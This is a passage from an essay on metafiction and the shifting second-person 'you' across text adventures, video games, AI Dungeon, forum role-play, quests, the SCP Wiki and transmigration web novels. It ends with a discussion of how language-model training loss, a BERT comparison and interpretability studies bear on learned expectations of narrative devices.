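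In *Toward a Theory of Interactive Fiction*, Montfort (2003) calls input that refers to the simulated world a command, and output that describes that world a reply. Any other input is a directive, including "save", "quit" and every typing mistake. Any other output is a report, such as "Are you sure you want to quit?"

A program can accidentally mix up the voice that handles commands with a voice inside the story. Montfort quotes a session of *Zork*, a text adventure from the late 1970s, in which the player types "ear the leaflet" and the parser replies that it doesn't understand "ear". The player then types "eat the leaflet" and is told, "I don't think that the leaflet would agree with you." The "I" that couldn't recognise a word now seems to be standing next to the character, advising against eating the leaflet. Montfort calls this an unintentional metalepsis.

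The first work of interactive fiction, *Adventure*, already used this "I". Montfort quotes its instructions to the player: "I will be your eyes and hands."

*A triangle of identities*, a chapter in the manual for Inform, a system for writing text adventures, distinguishes the player, the protagonist and the narrator. Graham Nelson, who wrote it, adds that the parser can seem like a fourth voice, and that in some games all its messages appear in square brackets. The narrator knows that it is a game, awards the points and often makes fun of the player. In Nelson's own *Curses* (1993), the narrator introduces Austin, "your incorrigible ginger cat". If the player orders Austin to go south, the narrator answers, "I can see you've never had a cat." Here "you" has switched from the protagonist, who has a cat, to the player, who apparently has never had one.

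### Stories built on the double "you"

In Tommy Herbert's *Bellclap* (2004), the player is a god. Bellclap is a worshipper who needs help getting home from a mountain temple, and a third character passes the god's orders on to him. According to IFWiki, a wiki about interactive fiction, the command "examine statue" means "tell voice to tell Bellclap to examine statue".

O'Brian's review *Bellclap by Tommy Herbert* quotes the game's response when the player, who acts as a god, types "x me" (short for "examine me"). The go-between explains that Bellclap can't see the god, then wonders if the order was meant for the go-between, "in which case you're looking radiant, sir". O'Brian enjoyed the experiment but felt "not very godly", because the game forbids most uses of divine power without explanation.

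Jon Ingold's *Fail-Safe* (2000) opens with radio static and a voice asking for help. The speaker is the only survivor on a crippled spaceship, and the player's commands are what someone says back over the radio. The game's replies use "I" because the survivor is describing the ship. Biltcliffe notes in *Don't Put Me On Hold* that Ingold disabled almost all the usual directives, including saving. This suits the story because nobody can save a radio conversation and return to it later.

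In *Lifeline 3 Minute Games* (2015), Emily Short, who also writes interactive fiction, calls *Fail-Safe* the classic story of this type. She points out that it avoids the common problem of a protagonist who should know things about their own life that the player doesn't. The person at the radio can be as ignorant as the player.

Splitting the roles can also endanger the character. In Michael Berlyn's *Suspended* (1983), the protagonist lies in a sealed cylinder and sends robots to do repairs. Montfort mentions that the player can order a robot to open the cylinder, which kills the protagonist.

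### Do games have a fourth wall?

Van de Mosselaer (2021), in *Breaking the Fourth Wall in Videogames*, reviews several scholars' arguments that games have no fourth wall, or that they break it all the time, and rejects that conclusion. The arguments arise because, if the player is already in the story, it is hard to see which wall a character could break.

One argument is that an actor who speaks to a theatre audience brings them into the fiction, while a player is in it from the start. Conway describes players as both audience and performers.

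Another argument is that games constantly refer to themselves. They display health bars and button prompts, and a character may announce that she is "overburdened" when the player has picked up too many items. Jørgensen infers that playing a game continually breaks any imagined fourth wall. Wireframe's *Breaking the fourth wall in video games for fun and profit* makes the same point about the instruction "press A to jump", which acknowledges someone outside the game.

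Van de Mosselaer replies that fiction, interactive or not, can't put real people in contact with fictional ones. It can only invite real people to imagine the contact. She then borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which a teacher suddenly calls on a student. The student was in the classroom all along, but their situation has still changed. Similarly, a player who is already part of a fiction can notice when a character addresses them unexpectedly.

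Van de Mosselaer considers a fourth-wall break to be a departure from the conventions of the medium. A health bar follows those conventions, because players treat it as information that the characters can't see. *Kingdom Hearts II* breaks them when a character called Stitch jumps onto the hero's health bar and licks it, which heals the hero. Controlling Sonic the Hedgehog is also normal, but he breaks the fourth wall when he taps his foot at a player who hasn't pressed anything for a while.

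This reply is convincing, since players can easily tell an ordinary health bar from one that an alien licks. But it means that a trick can stop breaking the fourth wall once enough games have copied it, much as Semeijn suggested that Deadpool's remarks may lose their effect with repetition.

Van de Mosselaer also argues that players can break the fourth wall themselves. In *Sekiro*, players trying to finish the game as fast as possible found a glitch that lets their ninja swim through the air. She says that by doing so, the ninja acknowledges that the world is artificial. This claim is less persuasive, because the ninja shows no sign of noticing anything wrong.

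Everyday usage is looser than that of either side in this dispute. According to *Together They Are Twofold* (2023), games journalists tend to use "breaking the fourth wall" for any metafictional experiment.

### Save files, disobedience and pop-up windows

In many famous examples, something the player does outside the story affects what happens inside it. Text adventures did this early on. In Steve Meretzky's *Planetfall* (1983), a robot called Floyd jokes when the player types "save", a command he shouldn't know about. *There's No Point in Saving Anymore* (2023) mentions an *X-Men* game from 1993 in which the player resets a training room by resetting the console.

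In *Metal Gear Solid* (1998), the villain Psycho Mantis shows off his psychic powers by commenting on other games saved on the player's memory card. He also asks the player to put the controller on the floor, then "moves" it by making it vibrate. The player can beat him by plugging the controller into the second controller port. He then complains that he can no longer read the player's mind.

*Undertale* (2015) makes the player feel guilty about reloading. Early on, the player may kill Toriel, a motherly character, and then learn from a talking flower called Flowey that it wasn't necessary. Many players then reload an earlier save and spare her. When they meet Flowey again, he says, "I know what you did." Reloading normally erases whatever happened after the save, but Flowey remembers the killing even though it never happened for anyone else in his world.

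*Doki Doki Literature Club* (2017) starts as a romance set in a school poetry club. The club's president, Monika, knows that she is in a game and deletes the other girls' character files so that she can be alone with the player. She addresses the player directly and may use the name of the computer's user account. To continue, the player has to delete Monika's own file from the game's folder.

The narrator of *The Stanley Parable* tells the story of Stanley, an office worker, in the past tense. A caption in TechRaptor's *Power and Control* describes the player's position: "You control Stanley, but you aren't Stanley." When the player reaches two open doors, the narrator says that Stanley went through the one on the left. If the player takes the other door, the narrator tries to steer Stanley back, and he gets crosser if the player keeps disobeying. Diderot's narrator boasted that he could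 send Jacques anywhere, but this narrator can't make Stanley follow the story.

In *OneShot*, the player guides a child called Niko through a dying world. Niko knows about the player and talks to them, but another character bypasses Niko and speaks to the player through pop-up windows that look like messages from the computer. As in *Bellclap*, the player is a separate being from the protagonist. *Together They Are Twofold* describes a similar game, whose heroine, a mouse called Quill, looks up and sees the player as a silent white spirit.

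### How these games become text

A language model trained on text can't feel a controller vibrate or find Monika's file. It learns about such moments from several kinds of writing that use "you" in different ways. The samples below come from an imaginary game in which a ticket inspector notices that the player has reloaded a saved game.

| Kind of text | Sample | Who "you" is |
|---|---|---|
| Script | "You left Ruth here last time, [player]. Then you reloaded." | The player |
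| Wiki | The inspector remembers if the player has reloaded. | No "you" |
| Walkthrough | Save before you talk to the inspector. | The person following the guide |
| Play transcript | > wait / You wait. The inspector looks at his watch. | Ruth and the player |
| Review | The inspector knows what you did, and it's chilling. | Anyone who might play |

A script gives the exact words but may not show what triggers them. If a file lists all of Flowey's lines, his accusation can appear next to lines for players who never killed anyone. The player's name is often a placeholder, like the "(Y/N)" in reader-insert fiction.

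Walkthroughs address only the player and treat the story as a procedure. A walkthrough for *Doki Doki Literature Club* presents a character's death as technical instructions to open a folder and delete a file.

Play transcripts keep the parser's errors and the double "you". The transcripts also appear in other kinds of writing, such as O'Brian's review and Montfort's essay.

A review can address its reader the way a game addresses its player, even when the critic dislikes the technique. Endless Mode's *Videogames Need to Stop Breaking the Fourth Wall* complains that *Thimbleweed Park* "knows you're a human" and makes fun of you for wanting to look at a painting. Here "you" refers to the article's reader, who may never have played the game.

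### AI Dungeon

In spring 2019, a student called Nick Walton made a text adventure without a parser, using OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to write whatever came next. The game started with a human-written paragraph about "you", and the model mostly continued in the second person, with some odd lapses. *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, an article on the game's history, reproduces a session in which one of the player's options begins, "You attack me with a slice of bread", although there is no "me" in the scene.

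For the second version, released that December, Walton used a much larger GPT-2 model and trained it further on 93 stories from ChooseYourStory, a website where readers choose what happens next. He picked the stories partly because they were in the second person. *Here Be Dragons* puts this extra text at 30 megabytes. GPT-2's original training text was more than a thousand times larger.

The AIDungeon project page shows how Walton laid out the stories. Each begins with a scene, such as "You are a survivor living in some place". The reader's choice follows on a new line, as "> You search for food", and the result comes after it, as "You search for food but are unable to find any".

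The ">" comes from old text adventures such as *Zork*, where the player follows it with a command like "eat the leaflet". In Walton's format, the line is instead a statement that a narrator could have made. The game rewrote players' input to match, so when someone typed "use my magic to rebuild the library", the model received "You use your magic to rebuild the library". Replacing "my" with "your" removed the distinction between the person typing and the wizard.

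The format also has no separate place for messages meant only for the player. The model can continue from any input, so it needs no error message for unknown words, and players undo a turn with a button. Some of the stories' authors may have addressed their readers, but what a model learns from the layout is that "you" is simply the hero.

The clearest trace of the added stories was that character names such as Count Grey and Doctor Kovas kept appearing in players' unrelated adventures. Writers at ChooseYourStory recognised some of their own characters. It is harder to tell how much the stories improved the model's use of "you", because Walton had also switched to a larger model and the game's openings were in the second person anyway.

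According to *Playing AI Dungeon*, a guide from Latitude, the company Walton founded, the model still receives a ">" before actions that players enter as deeds or speech. ToastyPigeon's *SpringDragon* shares a file with the same name and about the same size as Walton's, so other people can train models on what appear to be the same stories. Escouflaire's *Unintentionally Breaking the Fifth Wall* describes how language models have also begun to voice characters in existing games such as *Skyrim*.

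AI Dungeon had more than a million players by February 2020. Reviewers weren't sure how to judge a game that produced different text for everyone, so most posted long transcripts of their own sessions. Later web crawls could collect these transcripts, so a newer model may have learned some of its text-adventure style from GPT-2.

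## What do web serials, forum games and shared worlds add?

Some web fiction has several authors, who write in public, where readers can interrupt them. Unamuno had to write both sides of his argument with Augusto, but on a forum the line after Ruth's may come from another player or from a reader who wants her to do something else.

### Players and their characters

In forum role-play, each player writes for one or more characters, and the posts add up to a story. One post might read:

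> Ruth sat down on her suitcase. "Is there a hotel near here?" she asked the inspector.
>
> ((OOC: I'm away until Monday, so he can take his time answering!))

In an out-of-character (OOC) remark, a player speaks as themselves. Players often mark these remarks with "OOC", double brackets or both. The label "IC", for "in character", marks a return to the character.

Players need such remarks because they share control of the story. Role-players generally consider it bad manners to decide what someone else's character does. Before Ruth offers the inspector a bribe, her player may ask the inspector's player whether the inspector would take it.

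An out-of-character remark belongs to the real world, like an author's note, and the story normally carries on as if nobody had made it. It becomes metalepsis only if a character reacts to it. For example, the inspector's player could write that the inspector "had a strange feeling she wouldn't hear his answer until Monday".

Some players write their characters in the first person, so the "I" in "I'm exhausted" is Ruth when the sentence is outside the brackets and her player when it is inside them. If a cleaning program removed the brackets and the label, a reader would have to guess whether Ruth or her player was exhausted.

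### Readers who vote

A quest is a story in which readers choose the protagonist's next act. The author writes a scene and stops at a decision:

```
The inspector has fallen asleep with his keys on the desk.

[ ] Take the keys.
[ ] Wake him and ask for them.
[ ] Write-in
```

On forums such as Sufficient Velocity, voters copy the option they want into a post and put an X in the brackets, which lets a program count the votes. They can also choose "Write-in" and propose something else. The author then writes the next scene to fit the result.

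Voters also argue about what to do, and often call the protagonist "we", as in "We should take the keys before he wakes up." This "we" includes Ruth and everyone voting, whereas "you" in a text adventure refers to the character and only one player.

Unlike Diderot's narrator, a quest's author doesn't fully control the plot. The voters decide what Ruth tries to do, but the author decides whether the inspector wakes up. Ruth usually doesn't know about the vote, though the author may, as a joke, let her hear the voters' argument as voices in her head.

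Readers can also share control of a story without voting. On One Million Monkeys Typing, a website that ran from 2007 to 2011, users added snippets of 50 to 300 words. Each snippet could have up to three continuations, so a reader who disliked what happened to a character could write an alternative.

### *Homestuck*

Andrew Hussie's web comic *Homestuck* (2009–2016) imitates a text adventure. Its page titles are commands. Readers suggested many of the early ones and also named the four main characters. At the start, the narrator asks what to call a boy standing in his bedroom, rejects a rude suggestion and accepts "John Egbert". John soon gets a command to fetch his arms from a drawer, because Hussie has drawn him without any. The narrator answers that "your" arms are in a chest, and adds an insult taken from the rejected name. The insult applies both to John, who nearly had that name, and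 to whoever typed the command.

As the audience grew, Hussie stopped taking suggestions, partly because there were too many and partly to tell a more coherent story. But the comic kept its commands. A command telling John what to do looks the same whether a reader or Hussie thought of it, so the format alone is poor evidence that readers influenced the story.

Hussie also appears in the comic as a cartoon author. When a character called Doc Scratch takes over the narration, the cartoon Hussie intervenes to get it back. The villain Lord English later kills the cartoon Hussie, and the story continues. The rebels in *At Swim-Two-Birds*, by contrast, can't exist without Trellis's manuscript.

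### Comments under a chapter

Many serials keep readers' comments separate from the story. John McCrae, who writes as Wildbow, published the superhero serial *Worm* (2011–2013) on a blog where readers could comment under each chapter. They guessed what would happen next and pointed out typos.

Comments on such a page can be written years apart. One reader, who has just finished chapter eleven, is sure that Ruth will catch the morning train. Another, who read the whole serial years later, knows that there is no morning train. A crawler that saves the page afterwards collects both comments.

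### The SCP Foundation's files

The SCP Foundation is a fictional secret organisation that captures supernatural objects and creatures. Volunteers write its files on the SCP Wiki, which *Secured, Contained, Protected* (Dande, 2021) describes as the archive of a clandestine organisation. The project grew out of a 2007 post on 4chan's paranormal board, written as a report on how to guard a statue that kills people when nobody is looking at it. Other users copied the style, and by July 2026 the wiki had files on more than 10,400 objects, along with over 6,300 short stories.

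A typical file gives the object a number and a class, such as "Safe", "Euclid" or "Keter", that shows how hard it is to contain. Containment procedures come next, so readers learn what precautions the staff take before they learn what the object is. A description follows, often with interviews or experiment logs. Black bars and the words "data expunged" hide details from staff without the right clearance. *[Title Redacted per Order of the O5 Council]* (Nieminen, 2021) studies how this scientific style helps create horror in eight of the highest-rated files.

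The format puts the reader in the position of an employee consulting a database. A file can do this without addressing anyone or stating that it is fiction. Real readers also discuss and vote on each file on the site, and a file with too many votes against it gets deleted.

The file on SCP-7870 is a good example of the format. A researcher uses a robot to talk to the goddess Isis, who lives alone in a flooded underworld beneath the Nile. Isis asks whether the researcher can imagine "watching yourself become a story". She means that people have turned her real life into myth, though it sounds like a character discovering that she is fictional. A plain-text copy on Hugging Face keeps the headings and the speakers' names, but footnote numbers are attached to the ends of words, as in "Devourer2".

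### The licence and the dataset

Anyone may reuse the SCP Wiki's text under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 3.0. The wiki's *Image Use Policy* explains that people must credit the source and release anything they make from it under the same or a compatible licence. The founders may not have thought hard about the choice of licence, which Confic Magazine points out was the default on Wikidot, the wiki's host.

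The licence makes the wiki easy to package for training. *Dataset Card for SCP-RECURSAL* (Darok and KaraKaraWitch, 2024) describes a collection of files and stories from 2008 to 2022, totalling about 36 million tokens. Its creators removed ratings and author credits, which is awkward because the licence requires attribution. A model trained on the dataset would therefore learn from the Foundation's reports without the names of the people who invented them.

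The dataset's description is partly written as an SCP file. It classes the dataset as "Safe" and reports an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on it. The model's output was "[DATA EXPUNGED]", and the computer ended up in an incinerator. Darok and KaraKaraWitch invite the wiki's writers to use SCP-RECURSAL in their own stories.

Ai2's pool has about 225,000 times as many web tokens as this dataset, so one copy of the wiki would be a tiny part of it. But 36 million tokens is a lot of text in one distinctive format, so it's plausible that chatbots sometimes echo SCP writing, as some people claim.

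### The Foundation investigates its authors

The number SCP-001 has many competing entries, known as proposals. In S. Andrew Swann's proposal, posted in September 2011, SCP-001 is the people who write the SCP Wiki, who can change the Foundation's reality whenever they like.

The Foundation tries to suppress this knowledge. According to TV Tropes' *Recap Index*, the Foundation replaces the script of *The Matrix* and causes the car accident that badly injured the novelist Stephen King, because a draft of *The Dark Tower* came too close to the truth. King fits the plot because he appears in the published series as the author of his heroes' story.

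In the SCP Wiki's *Kate McTiriss's Proposal* (2014), the SCP-001 page is itself the danger, because any statement of fact on it comes true. A researcher, Mary Nakayama, discovers this, and her edits begin as an April Fools' joke and end with her becoming a god. The staff who have to document this can't safely write a plain description, so they report only what people thought, in phrases such as "It was the unanimous opinion".

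Later entries give the Foundation a Department of Pataphysics, which studies the Foundation's own fictionality. The French writer Alfred Jarry invented the word "pataphysics" for a mock science. On the wiki, it covers "theoretical realities existing below and above our own", as The Wake's *The Maturation of SCPs* (2023) puts it. The Foundation's authors live in the reality above, and the characters in stories that its staff write live in the one below.

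The SCP Wiki's *SCP-4410* shows how the department works. It presents three successive versions of a file about amateur writers who post stories online about a "PAC Institute", which is nearly identical to the Foundation. The first of these stories appears on 4chan in June 2007 and is about a statue that moves when nobody is watching.

At first the Foundation treats the stories as a source of intelligence, because many describe objects it holds. Among successful stories, 61% match an object in its database, and another 9% match something it discovers only later. Fewer than 1% of unsuccessful stories match an object it currently holds. The staff can't explain this pattern, but readers of the real wiki know that when voters reject a file, its monster usually disappears from the Foundation's world.

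By the second version, Latisha Benson, a literature specialist who now works in pataphysics, has concluded that the PAC writers are a self-portrait by the Foundation's authors. She thinks so because the PAC writers closely match what her department already knew about the Foundation's own story, which was mostly horror, written by amateurs and published online.

Benson also describes how the staff reacted to learning that they were fictional. The O5 Council, which runs the Foundation, panicked and gave people drugs to make them forget. Then they calmed down and decided that their experiences were as meaningful as before, and that authors who invent suffering are no worse than staff who do the same in their own stories. The department kept its motto, "Killing our Gods", because it sounds impressive.

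The Foundation then studies the authors' tastes to predict what kinds of objects might turn up, and promotes the PAC website to get more stories. One researcher makes a video game about the institute and disguises it as a fan's work, then makes a more ambitious one called *PAC: Containment Breach*. The second game has a real counterpart, *SCP – Containment Breach*, which brought many new members to the wiki in 2012. The file also mentions a PAC story that closely resembles the file on SCP-4410.

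The third version is darker. Some PAC writers can now make their stories happen, with passers-by in the minor roles. An author and a reader float over the body of a woman the story has killed. The reader takes out her wallet, looks at the photographs of her children and praises the way her death adds to the theme. "Plus one", he concludes, as if voting for a file. (The dead recover when the story ends, and the Foundation erases their memories.)

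Staff near such a story must act as though nothing unusual is happening and think of it as fiction. This more than halves their risk of becoming characters in it. The Foundation also tries to take the website down and kill the writers, but coincidences always prevent it, apparently because a narrative force protects them.

Other entries treat fictionality as a practical matter too:

- In the SCP Wiki's *Operation ÓverMeta*, a hacker called Reginald Impel breaks into the department's database and then claims to be the self-insert of a "Horror Writer Entity" named RimpleRimple. The roster gives his position as "Foetal".
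- In the SCP Wiki's *ADMONITION*, staff consider bringing back dead colleagues through a story world, which a machine runs on a dead director's brain.
- I. H. Pickman's proposal shows that the Foundation's world follows the rules of a story, and another entry uses this discovery to defeat a god.

According to TV Tropes, the Foundation usually tried to kill its authors in early stories of this kind, but became less hostile to them from roughly the wiki's fourth thousand files onwards.

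These stories also differ from *Niebla* in tone. Augusto pleads for his life, but the Foundation reports its discovery that it is fictional in the same calm third person it uses for its rules on guarding a statue. A search for characters who cry out that they are in a book would therefore miss most of these stories.

### Heroes who have read the book

Unlike the Foundation, which has to work out what kind of story it is in, the hero in a large group of Asian web novels has already read the story. Chinese readers call this genre *chuanshu*, or "transmigrating into a book".

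*Omniscient Reader's Viewpoint*, a Korean serial that began in 2018, is one of the best-known novels of this kind. Its hero, an office worker named Kim Dokja, is the only person who has read a very long web novel to the end. One evening on the underground, the novel's events start happening around him. A message orders the passengers to kill a living thing or die. Most think they must kill each other, but Dokja knows the scene and uses insects from a boy's collection instead.

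Dokja (whose name can mean "reader") has an ability called the Fourth Wall, which protects his mind by making terrible events feel like something he is reading. This reverses the usual meaning of the phrase, because his wall shields a reader from the story. The novel also has an audience of gods and legendary figures, who watch the disaster as a broadcast, comment on it and pay when they enjoy a scene.

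In Mo Xiang Tong Xiu's Chinese novel *The Scum Villain's Self-Saving System*, a reader who hated a web novel dies and wakes up as its villain. He knows that the hero, now his pupil, will eventually torture him to death, so he wants to be kind to the boy. But a computer-like voice called the System forbids him to act "OOC" (out of character) until he completes a first task. Role-players use the same term, but here it means behaving unlike the character. The web novel's author is also inside the story, so the reader can complain to him in person.

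Knowing the plot is useful only while the plot stays the same. When Dokja saves someone who dies in the book, the book becomes a less reliable guide. These heroes therefore have to choose between following a story they dislike and changing it, which loses them their advantage.

Like the self-inserts on AO3, such heroes usually think of themselves as real people among characters, and for the same reason their knowledge doesn't break the fourth wall by Semeijn's definition. They also differ from most characters in printed metafiction in treating the book as a source of information and spending less time asking whether anyone in it is real.

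### WritingPrompts

On the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, one person posts a premise and others reply with stories. An invented prompt might be "[WP] You miss the last train, and a voice describes you missing it." To separate fiction from conversation, the forum requires each direct reply to be a story or poem and puts other remarks under an automatic post at the top.

In 2018, Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin of Facebook published a dataset of about 303,000 of these stories with their prompts. They removed automatic posts, moderators' comments and very short stories, so the dataset lacks much of the conversation around the fiction.

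There seems to be no published count of prompts about characters who learn that they are fictional. Someone could make one from the dataset, but they would have to read a sample of the prompts and stories as well as search for keywords. A search for "fictional" or "character" would miss the prompt about the train and would find "Your favourite fictional character moves in next door", which may lead to a story in which nobody learns that they are fictional. Prompts and stories would also need separate counts, because one popular prompt can attract dozens of replies.

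Unlike most novels, prompts give away the discovery at the start. Readers of *The Comforters* gradually find out what is happening to Caroline Rose, but anyone who replies to the prompt about the train knows about the voice before starting to write.

### People and characters on the same page

A role-player may switch between speaking as themselves and as their character in every post, far more often than even Charlotte Brontë addressed her reader. Labels or brackets often mark exactly where the switch happens. Printed fiction has little like this, apart from plays with stage directions.

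Outsiders can also answer quickly and in their own words. Cervantes replied to Avellaneda in a book, which his readers had to wait for. If the author of a forum game asks whether Ruth should break a window, forty people may have voted by the evening, and one may have suggested checking whether the door is locked.

Most of these exchanges leave the fourth wall intact. The players and voters know that Ruth is fictional, but she rarely finds out about them, partly because of the brackets. Forum fiction therefore switches often between the real world and the story, but its characters seldom notice. The SCP Wiki's pataphysics files are a much richer source of characters who do.

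## How does a text predictor turn these conventions into expectations?

To predict text well, a language model must adjust its probabilities to the kind of text, much as an experienced reader expects different things from a Victorian novel and a forum quest. It does this without ever receiving a rule such as "Deadpool talks to the reader". The arithmetic of training explains why the probabilities must change with the kind of text, and it gives a rough idea of how strongly the model should expect metafiction at a given point in a story.

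### Why training favours the right frequencies

After each prediction, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

Suppose (all the numbers here are invented) that a corpus contains 100 passages that look alike up to a certain point. In 20 of them the narrator then addresses the reader, and in the other 80 the story simply goes on. If the model gives reader address a probability of q, its average loss at that point is:

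```
loss = -0.2 × ln(q) - 0.8 × ln(1 - q)
```

| Probability given to reader address | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.86 |

Narrators address the reader in 20 of these 100 passages, so the loss is lowest when the model gives reader address a probability of 20%. A model that treated it as impossible because it is less common would incur a very large loss on those 20 passages. Training therefore pushes the model to give any device, even a rare one, a probability that matches how often it occurs.

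Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so a model can't look up 100 identical openings. It has to generalise from openings that are similar in useful ways, such as coming from the same kind of document.

Suppose that half the passages come from imitations of Victorian novels, where the narrator addresses the reader at this point 20% of the time, and half come from thrillers, where the figure is 1%. A model that can't tell them apart does best by predicting 10.5% every time, for an average loss of 0.34. Telling them apart lowers the loss to 0.28, so training will reinforce any internal signal that separates the two, such as a response to dated spelling.

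A statistician would write the better prediction like this:

```
P(next | text so far) =
    sum over kinds of document of
    P(kind | text so far) × P(next | kind, text so far)
```

The model's prediction is an average over the kinds of document the text could come from, weighted by how likely each kind is. Each new sentence changes the weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes language models this way, arguing that a pretrained model implicitly infers a hidden "concept" behind the text it is given. It shows that this happens when the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unseen states.

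*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token training necessarily produces models that adapt to their context, especially if each training sequence comes from one source rather than a mix of sources. The experiments used synthetic data.

Real stories are messier than either setting. A parody of a Victorian thriller, for example, belongs to several kinds at once. A model also need not contain anything like a list of kinds. It is safer to say that low-loss prediction resembles identifying the kind of document than that the model carries out the calculation above.

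### A worked example

Imagine a corpus of one million stories, again with invented numbers. In 1% of them, a character says at some point that she is fictional. Two cues help to predict this:

- The author has labelled the story a parody. This is true of 30% of the stories with an aware character and 2% of the others, so the label is 15 times as common in stories with an aware character.
- A character hears a voice describing what she does. This happens in 40% of the stories with an aware character and 0.5% of the others, so it is 80 times as common.

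| Stories that fit so far | With an aware character | Without one | Share with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Labelled as parody | 3,000 | 19,800 | 13% |
| Labelled as parody, and a character hears the voice | 1,200 | 99 | 92% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. They start at 1 to 99, the parody label multiplies them by 15, and the voice multiplies them by 80, which gives 1,200 to 99.

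But the 92% in the last row is probably too high. It is correct only if the voice is as rare in parodies without an aware character as in other stories without one. Writers of parody like intrusive narrators, so the voice may well turn up in 4% of those parodies instead of 0.5%. That would put 792 stories in the "without" column instead of 99, and the share would drop to 60%. The voice would then be only 10 times as common in parodies with an aware character as in parodies without one. If every parody had such a voice, the share would stay at 13%, the same as for the parody label alone.

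A model can avoid the mistake a person makes by multiplying the two cues. It trains on whole stories in which the label and the voice occur together, so its loss is lowest when it gives the combined figure of 60%. It is more likely to be wrong about combinations that were rare in its training text.

A character might have a 60% chance of revealing, somewhere in a story, that she knows she is fictional. If she does so in one sentence, and that sentence is equally likely to be any of the story's 500, the chance that it comes next is only about 0.1%. A model can therefore give the revelation a low probability at every point and still produce it in most of its complete stories.

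### Five expectations

If this account is right, a base model should learn five expectations from the forms of metafiction in books, comics, fan fiction, games and web fiction. These are inferences from the writing and the loss argument, and each could be wrong.

A text predictor should produce metafiction rarely overall but often after the right cues. If a base model broke the fourth wall about as often after a plain realist opening as after the same opening with "Deadpool" in the title, that would be evidence against this expectation.

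A device should become more likely once it has appeared. Suppose that one novel in ten has a narrator who addresses the reader, and that these narrators do it 20 times in 300 pages. Before any address, the chance of one on a given page is about 0.7%. After one, it is nearly 7%, because the novel clearly has such a narrator. This should apply more to narrators than to characters, since characters often break the fourth wall for only a joke or two. To test this, researchers could take a story with one "dear reader" and replace that sentence with an equally old-fashioned one that addresses nobody. If the model addressed the reader equally often afterward in both versions, this prediction would be wrong.

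A model should also learn to expect these devices at certain points in a story. Fan fiction authors put their notes before and after a chapter, Fielding put his essays at the start of each book, and Thackeray put his puppets away at the end. When a whole plot depends on a discovery, the discovery tends to come late in novels and comics, but a writing prompt may give it in the first line. A model has no count of the remaining pages, so it has to rely on signs such as "Epilogue" or a villain's defeat. If a model used these devices equally often when continuing the same stories from the opening, middle and end, that would be evidence that it hasn't learned when they tend to appear.

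A model probably also learns stock phrases. "Dear reader", "A/N" and "I don't own these characters" each account for a large share of remarks of their kind. A model that had learned this would reuse such phrases about as often as people do in similar stories. Much more varied wording would be evidence that it hadn't learned this. If the wording were much more repetitive, there would have to be another explanation, such as later training or software settings that favour the most probable tokens.

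Finally, the outsider whom a character or narrator addresses should nearly always be a human author, reader or player. Unamuno, Brontë's reader and the person playing *Undertale* all fit, and exceptions such as She-Hulk's plot-writing machine and Bugs Bunny are rare. The expectation would be wrong if a base model, given openings that never mention AI, often wrote characters who spoke to a language model or complained about a prompt. Newer crawls contain more writing about chatbots, so the result could depend on when the developer collected the text.

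### What BERT learned from novels

If the loss argument is right, adding novels to a corpus will change a model's probabilities in recognisable ways. *Generative AI & Fictionality* tested this by training two versions of BERT from scratch, one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 2 billion words that included half a billion from self-published novels. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, so the study could compare the two versions by hiding words in texts that neither had seen.

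| Test text | Trained on Wikipedia only | Trained on Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% correct | 63% correct |
| Novels | 54% correct | 66% correct |

The model trained on mixed text predicted the novels better by about one bit per word, which means it gave the hidden words roughly twice the probability, averaged on a logarithmic scale. It did slightly worse on Wikipedia overall, perhaps partly because it had trained on less of Wikipedia, but it better predicted a couple of dozen words there, including "you", "she", "could", "know" and "something". It did worse on proper names such as "Michelle".

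The study also generated fifty sentences from each version. The Wikipedia model produced encyclopedia entries about elections and chart positions. About half of the mixed model's sentences included dialogue, as in "wait. our man died?", and another quarter described thoughts or actions.

The study then picked out the passages that the novels had made easiest to predict, one from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax. This is some evidence that models can learn what usually happens at important moments in a plot.

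The result for "you" doesn't show that BERT learned how narrators address readers. Characters in novels often say "you" to one another, and the study links much of BERT's gain to dialogue. The test passages were also only 100 words long, too short to show whether a model predicts that a narrator who has addressed the reader once will do so again.

BERT dates from 2018, is tiny by current standards, and fills gaps instead of continuing a text. The general finding that novels shift probabilities towards people, speech and possibility should hold for newer models, because it follows from the loss argument, but the particular list of words may not.

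### Looking for a narrator inside the model

Researchers can also find out what a model has learned about stories by examining its internal activity. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with three base models: GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu and colleagues used about 13,500 short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, novels and legal contracts. Other language models rated each passage for agency (how much it follows someone who experiences events), event sequencing and world building. The researchers looked for parts of the three models that were more active when the ratings were higher. The clearest results came from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to only some texts. In Llama, 1,211 features passed the test, about 0.1% of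 the total.

A correlation doesn't show that a model uses these features, so Liu and colleagues switched them off. This raised the loss more on passages with high narrative ratings, which didn't happen when they switched off the same number of random features. It also changed what the models wrote. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about an accident on the way to the shop. With the agency features off, it gave advice: "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

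The three groups of features didn't work independently. On a five-point scale, switching off Llama's agency features lowered the event ratings of its stories by 2.02 points, more than the 1.59 points from switching off the event features themselves. The world-building features had no special effect on world building. Automatic descriptions of the features were also unreliable, and for some of the features most closely linked to narrative, they mentioned only punctuation.

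Liu and colleagues assigned every selected feature to agency, events or world building, with no group for the narrator's voice. A feature that responded to "dear reader" would have gone into one of those three groups if it was selected. It might not have been, because the study set aside parts of the models that were more active on less narrative text, and a narrator's essay about writing novels would probably get low ratings for agency and events. Johnson and colleagues also left out the narrator's voice when they rated pretraining text.

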